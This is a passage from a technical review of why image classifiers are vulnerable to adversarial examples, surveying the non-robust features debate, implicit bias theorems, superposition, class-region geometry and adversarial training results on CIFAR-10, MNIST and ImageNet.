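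To a person, the training set looks mislabelled, because a picture of a bird, for example, might have the label "cat". Yet when the researchers chose the wrong classes at random, the new network trained on this set classified 63.3% of the ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. On Restricted ImageNet, the same procedure gave 87.9%. If the alterations merely exploited quirks of the first network, the new one could not have learned anything about real cats from them.

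In a harder version, Ilyas and colleagues always used the next class in the list as the new label, so every bird was labeled "cat" and every cat "deer". The visible shapes then predict the training labels perfectly, but a network that learned from them would call a real bird a cat. The new network gave the true label on 43.7% of test images and the shifted label on only 16.2%. When the alterations were made with an adversarially trained network, the share of true labels fell to 5.8% and the share of shifted labels rose to 65.5%.

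Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 and measured 62.0% accuracy with random classes and 33.4% with the next class.

Shared features would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Mądry and colleagues' altered images, for example, fooled a separately trained copy of the network on every test image. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the next-class images. Adversarial examples made for the original ResNet-50 most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images.

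### Do the results hold under the L-infinity limit?

The Euclidean limit of 0.5 is fairly small. Spread evenly over 3,072 values, it changes each by about 2.3/255, while a change of 8/255 to every value has a Euclidean length of 1.74. The two limits also allow different kinds of change, because a change within the Euclidean limit can be concentrated in a few pixels. The results therefore need to be tested separately under L-infinity attacks.

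The mislabelled-image result does carry over, though less strongly. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, repeated the next-class version with a ResNet-18 and ten steps of PGD. These are the shares of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, in per cent, on which the new network gave each label:

| Source | Limit on the change | True label | Shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | Euclidean, 0.5 | 43.7 | 16.2 |
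| Nakkiran | Euclidean, 2.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran | L-infinity, 8/255 | 23.7 | 40.4 |

In the L-infinity test, the network learned more from the visible shapes than from the alterations. It still gave the true label far more often than a network trained only on shapes would, so the alterations contained some general information about the classes.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, found the same effect on five sets of medical images, using random wrong classes and L-infinity changes of up to 4/255. With all classes weighted equally, networks trained on the altered images reached 59.24% accuracy on a set of tissue images (guessing gives 11%) and 81.62% on chest X-rays (guessing gives 50%). The ordinary networks kept at most 0.04% accuracy under AutoAttack with the same limit on changes.

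The experiment with rebuilt images carries over much less well. Crawford and colleagues' network, trained naturally on rebuilt images, kept 42.2% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD at 3/255, while a network trained on the originals kept 3.7%. At the usual 8/255, the figures were 2.0% and 0.7%. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured 12.37% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 for a network trained naturally on rebuilt images. Rebuilding the training images therefore raises the perturbation size at which accuracy collapses, but hardly changes accuracy at the usual 8/255.

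Crawford and colleagues found evidence that the rebuilt images still contain non-robust features. They trained a network on the rebuilt images, then used it to rebuild the training set again. The new images looked like their random starting points, as they do when a naturally trained network guides the rebuilding. The network had apparently learned fragile features from images that were supposed to lack them. Crawford and colleagues conclude that a dataset alone doesn't determine which features a network learns, because robust features themselves contain useful non-robust ones.

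The 2021 paper *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* also finds that robust and non-robust features are entangled. Some non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless in isolation but occur together with the shapes people recognise. These patterns may be less strange than the noise in an adversarial example makes them seem.

### Could ordinary features explain the mislabelled-image result?

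An attack could also add faint traces of ordinary, robust features. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by only 0.1. The feature is robust because the attack can't change its sign. If the experimenter assigns labels at random, the feature is initially unrelated to them, but shifting it by 0.1 towards each assigned label creates a slight correlation that a new network could learn.

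Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimates that such traces account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the random-class version. A control experiment by Ilyas and colleagues also suggests that the traces contribute. When an adversarially trained network made the alterations towards random classes, the new network still reached 25.2% accuracy, well above guessing.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they designed the next-class version to deal with this problem. In that version, the robust features start out strongly associated with the wrong label, so a small shift can't reverse the association. Its 43.7% accuracy is therefore better evidence than the random-class version's 63.3%, even though it is lower. The medical-image results used random classes and lack this safeguard, so part of their accuracy may come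 from leakage.

Another objection is that the new network copies the old one, since the old network guided every alteration. Engstrom and colleagues answer that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, so the new network can't be copying the old one's weights. If it copies the old network's features, those features must still be useful on new images, or the new network would classify those images badly. Later work has explained the result in other ways. For example, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) attributes it to interference between features that share the same directions inside a network.

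The definition is also open to criticism. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) combines a robust feature that predicts the label with a fragile one that predicts nothing, and the sum can still count as useful and non-robust. Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous, because for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that gives the same values on all the real data. Engstrom and colleagues accept that the definition is too loose, but point out that Goh's combined features couldn't produce the result of their own experiment. An attack would reverse only the fragile part, so the new network would learn to link the predictive part with the wrong class.

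### Adversarial examples with no useful feature

Nakkiran's main objection is that many adversarial examples don't involve useful features at all. To find them, he trained ten extra networks of the same design and changed the direction of each PGD step to

−( ∇ₓL(f, x, target class) + average over i of ∇ₓL(fᵢ, x, correct class) )

The first term pushes the attacked network f towards the wrong class, while the second keeps the ten other networks fᵢ on the right one. A pattern that all the networks use would fool the others too, so the search avoids such patterns.

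At an L-infinity budget of 8/255, this attack made the network predict the chosen wrong class on 98.6% of images, almost as often as ordinary PGD (99.6%). But when Nakkiran gave the altered images to a newly trained network, it predicted the chosen class 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD. A network trained on the altered images with next-class labels gave the true label on 2.5% of test images and the next class on 75.9%, so it had learned the shapes in the images and nothing useful from the alterations.

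He also built a dataset that, on any reasonable definition, has no non-robust features. Each image is all black or all white, with pixel values near −1 or +1 and a little random noise, and 10% of the images have the wrong label. A linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 on this task. But after a ResNet-18 fit 99.9% of its 10,000 training labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 fooled it on almost every test image. The network was robust when training stopped after one pass through the data, so the fragility came from fitting the wrong labels.

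Engstrom and colleagues accept both results. They say they meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so repairing a network's flaws would not be enough. They also argue that if PGD added only slight traces of useful features, a network trained on next-class images would mostly give the shifted label. In their Euclidean test the network mostly gave the true label, but in Nakkiran's L-infinity test it mostly gave the shifted one, so this part of their reply is weaker for the attacks that produce the near-zero scores.

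Crawford and colleagues measured how often an ordinary attack uses each kind of weakness. They attacked a naturally trained CIFAR-10 network with 100 steps of PGD, then ran the original and altered images through four more networks trained the same way. Their score is 0 if the four networks' outputs don't change, and 1 if they change as much as they do between two clean images of the two classes. A score below 0.1 suggests a flaw peculiar to the attacked network, and the table gives the share of successful adversarial examples that scored this low.

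| L-infinity budget | Share scoring below 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

At small budgets, PGD often succeeds by exploiting flaws specific to one network, but at the standard budget of 8/255 it nearly always changes patterns that the other networks also use. On average, an L-infinity change of 0.013, less than half the standard budget, was enough to alter those shared patterns. However, the five networks have the same design and training data, so they may also share some flaws unrelated to useful features.

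The two kinds of example also respond differently to the flips, small rotations, crops and colour changes that Crawford and colleagues used in training. At 16/255, 95.1% of ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong class after these changes. Only 3.9% of the examples made with Nakkiran's method kept their wrong class, and 85.7% went back to the correct one.

At 8/255, only a small share of the adversarial examples that PGD finds exploit a network's individual flaws, but Nakkiran's attack finds examples that do so for nearly every image. Most images therefore have both this kind of adversarial example and the kind that exploits non-robust features. A network that ignored every non-robust feature could still fail because of its individual flaws.

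### How useful are these features?

Li and colleagues question whether non-robust features should be called useful, since the tests above all use labelled training data. They rebuilt CIFAR-10 images with a naturally trained classifier, then used the rebuilt images to train networks by three methods that don't need labels. Contrastive learning matches altered copies of the same picture, masked image modelling fills in hidden patches, and a diffusion model removes noise. They then trained a simple linear classifier on what each network had learned.

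For each method, Li and colleagues divided the accuracy reached with robust or non-robust features by the accuracy after training on the original images. The lowest ratio across the three methods and ordinary labelled training was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, non-robust features scored 0.645 with labelled training but only 0.074 with contrastive learning. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one kind of training.

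That is a good reason not to treat non-robust features as general knowledge about the pictures. It weakens the explanation of near-zero accuracy less, because these classifiers train with labels, and a shortcut that works for labelled training is enough to make them fragile. Networks trained without labels can be fragile too. Li and colleagues found that the non-robust features of those networks also transfer poorly to other methods, so each kind of training may lead to its own fragile patterns.

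The features can also stop helping when the images change. On Mouton and colleagues' tissue images, an ordinary network was 88.55% accurate and an adversarially trained one was 76.08% accurate. After corruptions such as blur, noise and JPEG compression, the ordinary network fell to 24.89% and the adversarially trained one to 45.78%. The adversarially trained network did better under corruption on four of the five image sets, all except the chest X-rays.

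In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that non-robust patterns sometimes mislead a network even on unaltered photographs. They compared a naturally trained ResNet-50 with one adversarially trained against small L-infinity changes, using the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Only the natural network was right on 8.61% of the images, and only the adversarially trained one was right on 4.50%. The figures were similar when the adversarial training used Euclidean changes instead.

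In the Euclidean comparison, Zhang and colleagues then removed fine detail from the images that only the robust network had classified correctly. The natural network's accuracy on them rose from 0% to 31.8%, which suggests that the fine detail had caused errors. But they had selected these images because the natural network got them wrong, so almost any change would correct some of the errors. Cropping 2% from the edges, for instance, removed about a third of the images from the group but added about as many others.

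## Why does gradient descent arrive at a fragile network when robust ones exist?

Natural training could in principle produce a robust network, since Yang and colleagues showed that a standard design can fit CIFAR-10 images both with and without attacks. The natural training loss hardly favors a fragile network over a robust one. Many settings of the weights fit the training images, and the training algorithm ends at one of them. Researchers call the algorithm's tendency to reach some of these settings rather than others its implicit bias.

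### Which linear classifier does training choose?

The preference is easiest to see in linear classifiers. If each image has more pixel values than there are training images, infinitely many linear classifiers can label every training image correctly. Once all the labels are right, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so gradient descent keeps increasing the weights while their direction converges. That direction alone determines the predictions.

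Suppose the only two training images are x and −x, with opposite labels. (Subtracting the average image makes negative pixel values possible.) In x, one strong pixel has the value 1 and 100 weak pixels have the value 0.1. Three training methods, all starting from zero weights, reach different classifiers:

- Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which here is proportional to the pixel's value.
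- Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest gradient, which is always the strong pixel's.
- Sign gradient descent changes every weight by the same amount.

The table gives the smallest change to x that reaches the decision boundary, measured in three ways. The L1 size is the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels.

| Method | Strong weight : weak weight | L-infinity | Euclidean | L1 |
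|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1 : 0.1 | 0.18 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Coordinate descent | 1 : 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign gradient descent | 1 : 1 | 0.11 | 1.09 | 11 |

Each method gives the largest possible distance in one column. Gradient descent does best against Euclidean changes, but an L-infinity attacker can fool its classifier with less than a fifth of the change that coordinate descent's classifier would withstand. Relying on the weak pixels increases the Euclidean distance, but it also lets an L-infinity attacker influence the output through 100 more pixels.

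Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) show in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* that this pattern holds for any two classes that a linear classifier can separate. They combine an earlier theorem about implicit bias with a result from robust optimisation. In their tests on artificial data, the gaps between the methods grew as the ratio of dimensions to examples rose. Adding a very small penalty on the L1 norm of the weights also led to the classifier most robust to L-infinity changes.

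The network's design also affects which function gradient descent favours. A two-layer convolutional network without ReLU units can only compute linear functions, but gradient descent favours a different linear function when training this network than when training a plain linear model. Faghri and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier is as robust as possible to changes whose size is limited at each spatial frequency instead of at each pixel.

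Gradient descent therefore has no general tendency towards fragility. In linear models it maximises a kind of robustness, but not robustness to L-infinity attacks. These guarantees cover only the training images and don't extend to deep ReLU networks.

### Small weights can mean a close boundary

For two-layer ReLU networks, the bias can hurt robustness even to Euclidean changes. Write N(x) for the output of a network with weights θ, whose sign decides between labels y = +1 and y = −1. Once the network labels all its training images correctly, further training with the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, moves the direction of the weights towards a stationary point of this problem:

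minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training image i

Training thus favours small weights that still give every training image an output with the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1. In a linear classifier, smaller weights with the same output put the decision boundary farther from the image. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) gives an example of a two-layer network where this does not hold.

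This example uses d training images with d values each. Image i has the value √d in position i and zero everywhere else. The first half of the images are labeled positive and the rest negative. Both networks below have one neuron for each image. Each network adds the outputs of the positive images' neurons and subtracts the outputs of the negative images' neurons.

Robust network: neuron i computes ReLU( 2xᵢ/√d − 1 )

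Fragile network: neuron i computes ReLU( xᵢ/√d )

Both networks output exactly +1 or −1 on every training image. In the robust network, the −1 inside the ReLU acts as a threshold, so a neuron outputs zero until the value at its own position reaches √d/2. The fragile network has smaller weights and no thresholds, so it does better on the minimisation problem, but all its neurons respond to the slightest increase in their inputs.

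With d = 3,072, the training value √d is about 55. An attacker can cancel the fragile network's output on a positive image by adding 0.036 at each of the 1,536 negative positions. This change has a Euclidean length of 1.4. The robust network withstands any change of Euclidean length up to 27.7. Its L-infinity limit is also 27.7, about 770 times that of the fragile network.

Vardi and colleagues prove that training leads to fragile networks whenever the training images have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another. If there are m images, split fairly evenly between the classes, a change of length about √(d/m) is enough to flip the output on any of them. Flipping the output of a robust network on the same images takes a change proportional to √d. The attacker can use one pattern for every image, the sum of the positive images minus the sum of the negative ones, and subtract it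 from positive images or add it to negative ones. The theorem holds for any number of neurons and any starting weights, as long as training reaches a point where the network classifies every training image correctly.

CIFAR-10 is far from meeting the theorem's condition on the images. With 3,072 values per image, the theorem allows at most 1,024 training images, even if they are exactly perpendicular. CIFAR-10 has 50,000, and they are far from perpendicular. The theorem also covers only attacks on the training images.

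In experiments, Vardi and colleagues used up to d^1.5 random points, well beyond the theorem's limit, in as many as 1,000 dimensions. In every setting, at least 92% of the points had outputs within 10% of the smallest one. A single pattern much shorter than √d flipped the classification of all these points. Widening the network from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

### When the images form clusters

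*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to unseen images and much larger training sets. It assumes that the data form k clusters, such as cats seen from the side and cats seen from the front. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular, all images in a cluster have the same label, and each class has a sizeable share of the clusters.

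A robust network for such data has one neuron per cluster, each with a threshold that keeps it inactive on the other clusters, and fooling this network takes a change longer than √d/8. Training converges to a network that also classifies new images correctly, but a change of length about √(d/k) can fool it. Again, a single pattern works on nearly every image, and it works against every two-layer network that training might reach. If the clusters are tight, even copying the label of the nearest training image is more robust than the trained network.

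The theorem is stated for Euclidean length, but part of it also applies to L-infinity changes. Changing each of the d values by at most 1/8 gives a total change of Euclidean length at most √d/8, which the robust network withstands. If the attacker's pattern is spread evenly over the image, the trained network fails at a change of about 1/√k per value, which shrinks as the number of clusters, k, grows.

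These distances also show that the network's fragility changes during training. The table compares them for images of length √d, ignoring constant factors. The figure for random weights comes from Daniely and Mehalel's theorem and similar ones.

| Network | Change that flips the answer | With d = 3,072 and k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1 | 1 |
| Trained on clusters | √(d/k) | 18 |
| Most robust possible | √d | 55 |

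On clustered data, training moves the boundary away from the images but stops well short of where it could be.

The proof again needs unrealistic conditions. If the images in a cluster scatter as widely as the centres, the conditions fail at 3,072 dimensions for any number of clusters. If the scatter is only 1/√d per value and the centres are exactly perpendicular, the conditions allow nine clusters. The same conclusion might hold with looser constants, but nobody has shown that photographs meet any version of these assumptions.

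### Feature averaging

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, work out what the neurons learn in a similar setting. Each neuron ends up pointing towards the average of all the cluster centres in its class. If μⱼ is the centre of cluster j, the trained network behaves like

f(x) = ReLU( Σ μⱼ·x over positive clusters ) − ReLU( Σ μⱼ·x over negative clusters )

This network is fragile. If the centres are rescaled to length 1 and half of the k clusters are positive, the first term is 1 and the second is 0 at a positive centre. An attacker can make both terms 1/2 by subtracting 1/k of every positive centre and adding 1/k of every negative one, and any further push in that direction flips the answer. The change that makes the terms equal has length 1/√k, which is 0.32 for ten clusters and 0.1 for 100. A network with separate neurons for the clusters can withstand changes of up to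 about 0.71, half the distance between two centres, however many clusters there are.

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, had conjectured this outcome and explained why it is likely. When training starts from very small weights, each neuron's weight vector first changes direction and only later grows. It turns towards a weighted sum of the training images that activate the neuron. With ReLU units, all the activating images from the neuron's class have equal weight, so the vector turns towards their average.

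One proposed alternative to the ReLU unit raises the ReLU's output to a power p and divides it by the length of the neuron's weight vector to the power p − 1. Each image's pull on the neuron is then proportional to the cosine of the angle between them, raised to the power p − 1. Suppose a neuron has cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 with two perpendicular cluster centres. With ordinary ReLU units, where p = 1, the two centres pull equally, and the neuron moves towards the direction midway between them, which has a cosine of 0.71 with each. With p = 3, the pulls are in the ratio 0.64 to 0.36, and the neuron moves towards a direction with cosines of 0.87 and 0.49. The nearer centre pulls harder as the neuron approaches it, so the neuron tends to specialise in one cluster.

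Min and Vidal proved only the early preference for averages or single clusters, and only on a simplified dataset. Experiments on ten artificial clusters agreed with the full conjecture. Li and colleagues then proved the ReLU half of the conjecture for exactly perpendicular clusters and a network whose second layer stays fixed. Their proof needs the number of input values to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters. For ten clusters, that is ten billion values if the unspecified constant in the bound is 1.

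### Tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Both groups tested the idea on real images by merging classes so that each class contained known clusters. Min and Vidal trained a network with 500 hidden neurons to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones, then ran an L-infinity attack on it. Accuracy under attack rose with p, and clean accuracy was slightly higher for p above 1 than for ordinary ReLU units.

The hidden layer's responses were more varied than with ReLU units, but the neurons hadn't learned individual digits, which the theory suggests they would. The new units also improved robustness on the ordinary ten-digit task, where the known clusters are already separate classes. They clearly helped, but probably not only by preventing the averaging of digits.

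Li and colleagues changed the labels instead of the units. They trained one ResNet-18 to tell even digits from odd and another to recognise all ten digits, then tested both on telling even from odd. They did the same on CIFAR-10 with two groups of five classes. In both cases, the network trained on ten labels was more accurate under Euclidean PGD attacks. This fits their theorem that cluster labels lead gradient descent to learn each cluster separately. Li and colleagues also construct a fragile network that predicts the cluster labels perfectly, so the labels alone don't guarantee robustness. Gradient descent doesn't arrive at that network, so its implicit bias favours robustness here.

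In another CIFAR-10 test, only the last two layers were trained, on top of an existing network. When the ten classes were grouped under two labels, each neuron responded about equally to all five classes in its group, whereas with ten labels it responded mainly to one class. But the existing network had already been trained on CIFAR-10, so the classes were probably well separated before the test began.

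The ten-label network in these comparisons is an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, and such classifiers keep almost no accuracy at 8/255. Averaging over the ten labelled classes therefore can't be the main reason for the near-zero scores. Feature averaging could still explain them if networks merge clusters within a class, such as different breeds or poses of dog, but neither group tested for that.

### More features than dimensions

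A network can also mix features through superposition. A layer with n neurons has only n mutually perpendicular directions. If most features are absent from most images, the layer can represent many more than n features by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Reading one feature then picks up a little of the others. On ordinary images few features are active at once, so a small negative bias in the next layer can suppress the interference.

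An attacker can instead activate many overlapping features together. Suppose a layer spreads 100 features of length 1 evenly over 20 dimensions. The squared overlaps between any one feature and the other 99 then add up to 4. By making small changes to those 99, with a combined Euclidean length of 1, the attacker can shift the reading of the remaining feature by 2 without changing that feature directly. In a deep network, the false readings become inputs to the next layer, where the attacker can do the same thing again.

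Elhage and colleagues proposed this link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), and Gorton and Lewis tested it further. Their toy network was trained to compress 100 features into 20 hidden values and reconstruct them. They trained 30 copies on data in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time. Rarer features led to more superposition, and copies with more superposition were generally easier to attack. However, vulnerability dipped when features shared dimensions in pairs, pointing in opposite directions.

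They also tested the reverse and found that training the toy networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs reduced superposition. In one pair of networks they examined closely, the ordinary one had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one. But robust networks often withstood attacks better than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features probably matters too.

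The two experiments aren't equally strong evidence. The first makes features rarer, which also changes the test data, so it doesn't isolate the effect of superposition. The second keeps the data the same, but its result shows that robustness affects superposition, not the reverse.

Gorton and Lewis studied real networks, using ImageNet ResNet-18s, one trained naturally and the others trained adversarially against L2 attacks of different sizes. Nobody can count a real network's features directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild a layer's activity from a few features at a time. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders rebuilt the robust networks' activity more accurately than the natural network's, which suggests that the robust networks have less superposition.

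Attacked images also activated more features in the last stage of the network, with an average of 128 for FGSM and 351 for PGD, compared with 126 for clean images. This fits the idea that an iterative attack exploits interference that a single step misses. But any unusual image might activate extra features, whether or not interference caused the misclassification.

Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they couldn't change the amount of superposition in ResNet-18 and measure the effect on its robustness. They know of no reason besides reduced superposition why an autoencoder should reconstruct a robust network's activity more easily. But adversarial training could plausibly make a layer's activity vary in fewer directions, which would make it easier to reconstruct even if the features overlapped as much as before. The experiments make superposition a credible contributor, but they don't show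 how much of a real network's fragility it causes, and they don't cover larger networks or L-infinity training.

### The size of a class region

Salvatore and colleagues define a class region as the set of all images that a network assigns to that class with more than 90% probability. To sample from it, they start from random noise, with each pixel value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and follow the gradient until the probability passes 90%.

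They then estimate how many dimensions the samples span. Their main measure is the participation ratio. If λⱼ is the variance of the samples along the jth principal direction, it is

(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²

The participation ratio equals 10 if the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the rest. It was about 3,060 out of 3,072 for a naturally trained CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. A second measure, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs.

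An undefended ImageNet ResNet-50 gave a similar result, with over 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, and so did CLIP, with more than 135,000. CLIP's region for a string of random letters was as large as its region for "a photo of a bedroom".

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region spanning nearly all dimensions must pass close to every image, so a small change is enough to enter it. They illustrate this with an ellipsoid of d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is roughly

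(D − d)/6 + max( 0, √(d/6) − R )²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term measures the distance in directions that the ellipsoid doesn't span, so it disappears when d equals D. In their simulation with D = 3,072 and radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. (The formula treats the ellipsoid as a sphere, and gives only about 11 in the second case.)

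Even a squared distance of 50 is out of reach for the usual attack, since changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a squared length of about 3. The ellipsoid example explains why extra dimensions bring a region closer, but not why a real network fails under such small changes.

They also compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. The more robust networks had class regions that had fewer dimensions and were farther from random images. The most robust still had a participation ratio of about 250. In one network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the regions for deer, dogs and horses had ratios between 80 and 140, and some samples from them looked like the right animal. Samples from the naturally trained network looked like noise.

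### A cause or a restatement?

There are good reasons to doubt that the number of dimensions is itself the cause. A network's probabilities change continuously with the image, so every image in a class region has a small ball around it that also lies in the region. The region therefore has all 3,072 dimensions by the usual mathematical definition, whether or not the network is robust. The participation ratio instead measures how evenly the samples vary.

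The sampling method also affects the result. Random noise already varies almost equally in all 3,072 directions. If a network is so fragile that a tiny change to the noise makes it confidently predict "cat", the samples are still nearly the original noise, so their participation ratio will be high. Consistent with this, the natural network's samples had variances clustered around 0.1 in all directions, close to the 0.083 of the starting noise. A high ratio may therefore result from fragility, and its correlation with distance is partly built into the method.

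The comparison with photographs isn't quite exact either. A person would still call a photograph of a cat a cat after any change within 8/255, so the set of images that people call cats also extends in every direction, and photographs of cats are only a small part of it.

A classifier can be robust even if some of its class regions are large. The classifier that sorts images into light and dark by their average pixel value is very robust on pure white and black images, but it needs only a slight shift to accept most noise images, so its samples would span nearly all dimensions. Among the 18 networks, one with 43.21% robust accuracy had a participation ratio of 3,016 for frogs, only slightly below the natural network's average.

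The measurements still show that natural networks are confident about vast numbers of images that people can't recognize as anything, which accuracy under attack doesn't reveal. Adversarial training reduces this even though that isn't its objective. This helps describe the fragile networks that training reaches, but it doesn't explain why training reaches them.

### Predictions that would separate the explanations

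The explanations based on implicit bias, superposition and large class regions may all be partly right. In each, a fragile network responds to many directions at once, and an attacker adds up many small responses. Natural training does little to prevent this because ordinary images rarely push in all those directions together. But the explanations lead to different predictions about what would help.

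In the two-layer theorems, extra neurons don't make a network more robust. If crowding is the problem, though, a wider network should be more robust because it has more room, unless it uses that room to store more features. Xu and colleagues' narrower and wider CIFAR-10 networks both scored zero at 8/255, but that budget is too large to reveal a modest advantage. Testing several widths at 1/255 and measuring superposition in each would be more informative.

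If feature averaging is an important cause of fragility, training on finer labels should make a network more robust. One could test this by training a network on CIFAR-100's 100 classes and another on broader groups of those classes, then comparing their accuracy on the broader groups under the same small L-infinity attack. Superposition gives no reason to expect finer labels to help, and they might even hurt if the network has to store more features to tell similar classes apart.

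Testing the claim about class regions requires an experiment that shrinks them without using attacked images, for example by penalising confident predictions on noise. If the participation ratio fell while accuracy under a strong attack stayed near zero, large class regions would be a symptom of fragility rather than its cause.

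## How far above zero can a change of training lift accuracy?

Adversarial training offers the best controlled test of how far natural training is to blame for the near-zero scores. It can use the same network design and the same photographs, and change only the objective. Natural training minimises the average loss on unmodified images, whereas adversarial training minimises the average of the highest loss anywhere in each image's L-infinity ball:

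minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ max over x′ in B(xᵢ, ε) of L(θ, x′, yᵢ)

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the trainer's.

Mądry and colleagues train on this objective by repeating four steps:

1. Take a small batch of training images.
2. Attack each image with k steps of PGD, using the network's current weights.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, at the attacked images.
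4. Adjust the weights to lower that loss, then discard the attacked images.

The third step doesn't account for how a change in the weights also changes which image in the ball is worst. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this omission for smooth functions if the attack finds the exact maximum. ReLU networks aren't smooth and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but in Mądry and colleagues' experiments the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

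### The cost of k extra gradients

Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so training with k steps takes roughly k + 1 times as much computation as natural training. Shafahi and colleagues found that natural training on CIFAR-10 took 780 minutes, while training with seven PGD steps took 5,418, about seven times as long.

Their "free" method avoids nearly all of the extra computation. A single backward pass can produce gradients for both the weights and the pixels, so the method updates the network and the attack in the same step. It trains on each batch m times in a row so that the attack can build up, and makes m times fewer passes through the dataset to compensate.

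| Training on CIFAR-10 | Minutes | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 780 | 95.01 | 0.00 |
| Free, m = 8 | 785 | 85.96 | 46.19 |
| PGD, seven steps | 5,418 | 87.25 | 45.29 |

The first two networks have the same design, the same training images and almost the same training time, so extra computation can't explain why one keeps 46% accuracy and the other keeps none.

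### Natural and adversarial training compared

The table gives accuracy in per cent at the usual budgets. The CIFAR and SVHN figures come from Zhang and Wang, who trained both versions of each network and attacked them with 100 steps of PGD. The MNIST figure for adversarial training comes from Mądry and colleagues' network under their strongest PGD test, which used 100 steps and 20 starts. They tested their natural MNIST network only with FGSM, so the zero for natural training comes from Wang and Yu's similar network under ten steps of PGD.

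| Dataset | Natural, clean | Natural, attacked | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2 | 0.0 | 98.8 | 89.3 |
| SVHN | 97.2 | 0.1 | 93.9 | 46.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.6 | 0.0 | 85.7 | 44.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.0 | 0.0 | 59.9 | 22.3 |

The gain is large on every dataset, but clean accuracy falls sharply on the two CIFAR datasets. The error rate on clean images more than triples on CIFAR-10, from 4.4% to 14.3%, and almost doubles on CIFAR-100, from 21.0% to 40.1%. On MNIST, clean accuracy falls by only 0.4 percentage points.

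The gain persists under stronger attacks. RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues at 44.04% under AutoAttack. The SVHN figure may be a little too high, since *CIFS* (2021) reports 40.60% under AutoAttack for a smaller PGD-trained network (ResNet-18).

The two kinds of training also seem to leave networks with different weaknesses. Mądry and colleagues altered images to attack a naturally trained CIFAR-10 network, then gave those images to the adversarially trained one. It classified 86.0% correctly, compared with 87.3% of clean images.

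### Why training on single-step attacks can fail

Producing the attacked images with FGSM would take little compute, but the trained network can learn to defeat FGSM without becoming robust. One way this happens is label leaking. FGSM computes its change from the correct label, so a network that sees enough of these changes can learn to infer the label from the added pattern instead of the picture. Zhang and Wang note that accuracy on attacked images can then exceed accuracy on clean ones during training. When the budget was large, Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained networks did badly on clean images and had no robustness to PGD.

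Catastrophic overfitting is a sudden version of the same failure, in which the network's loss surface becomes so curved that a single attack step no longer finds a high loss. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's CIFAR-10 network, described earlier, lost all its accuracy under PGD within one pass through the training data. *Make Some Noise* (2022) shows how the outcome depends on the budget, using a WRN-28-10 on SVHN. The middle columns give accuracy under attack, in per cent, for networks trained and tested at each budget.

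| Single-step training | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 | Clean, at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.0 | 31.5 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 91.1 |
| FGSM from a random start | 83.8 | 66.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 94.7 |
| N-FGSM | 84.1 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 40.5 | 88.9 |

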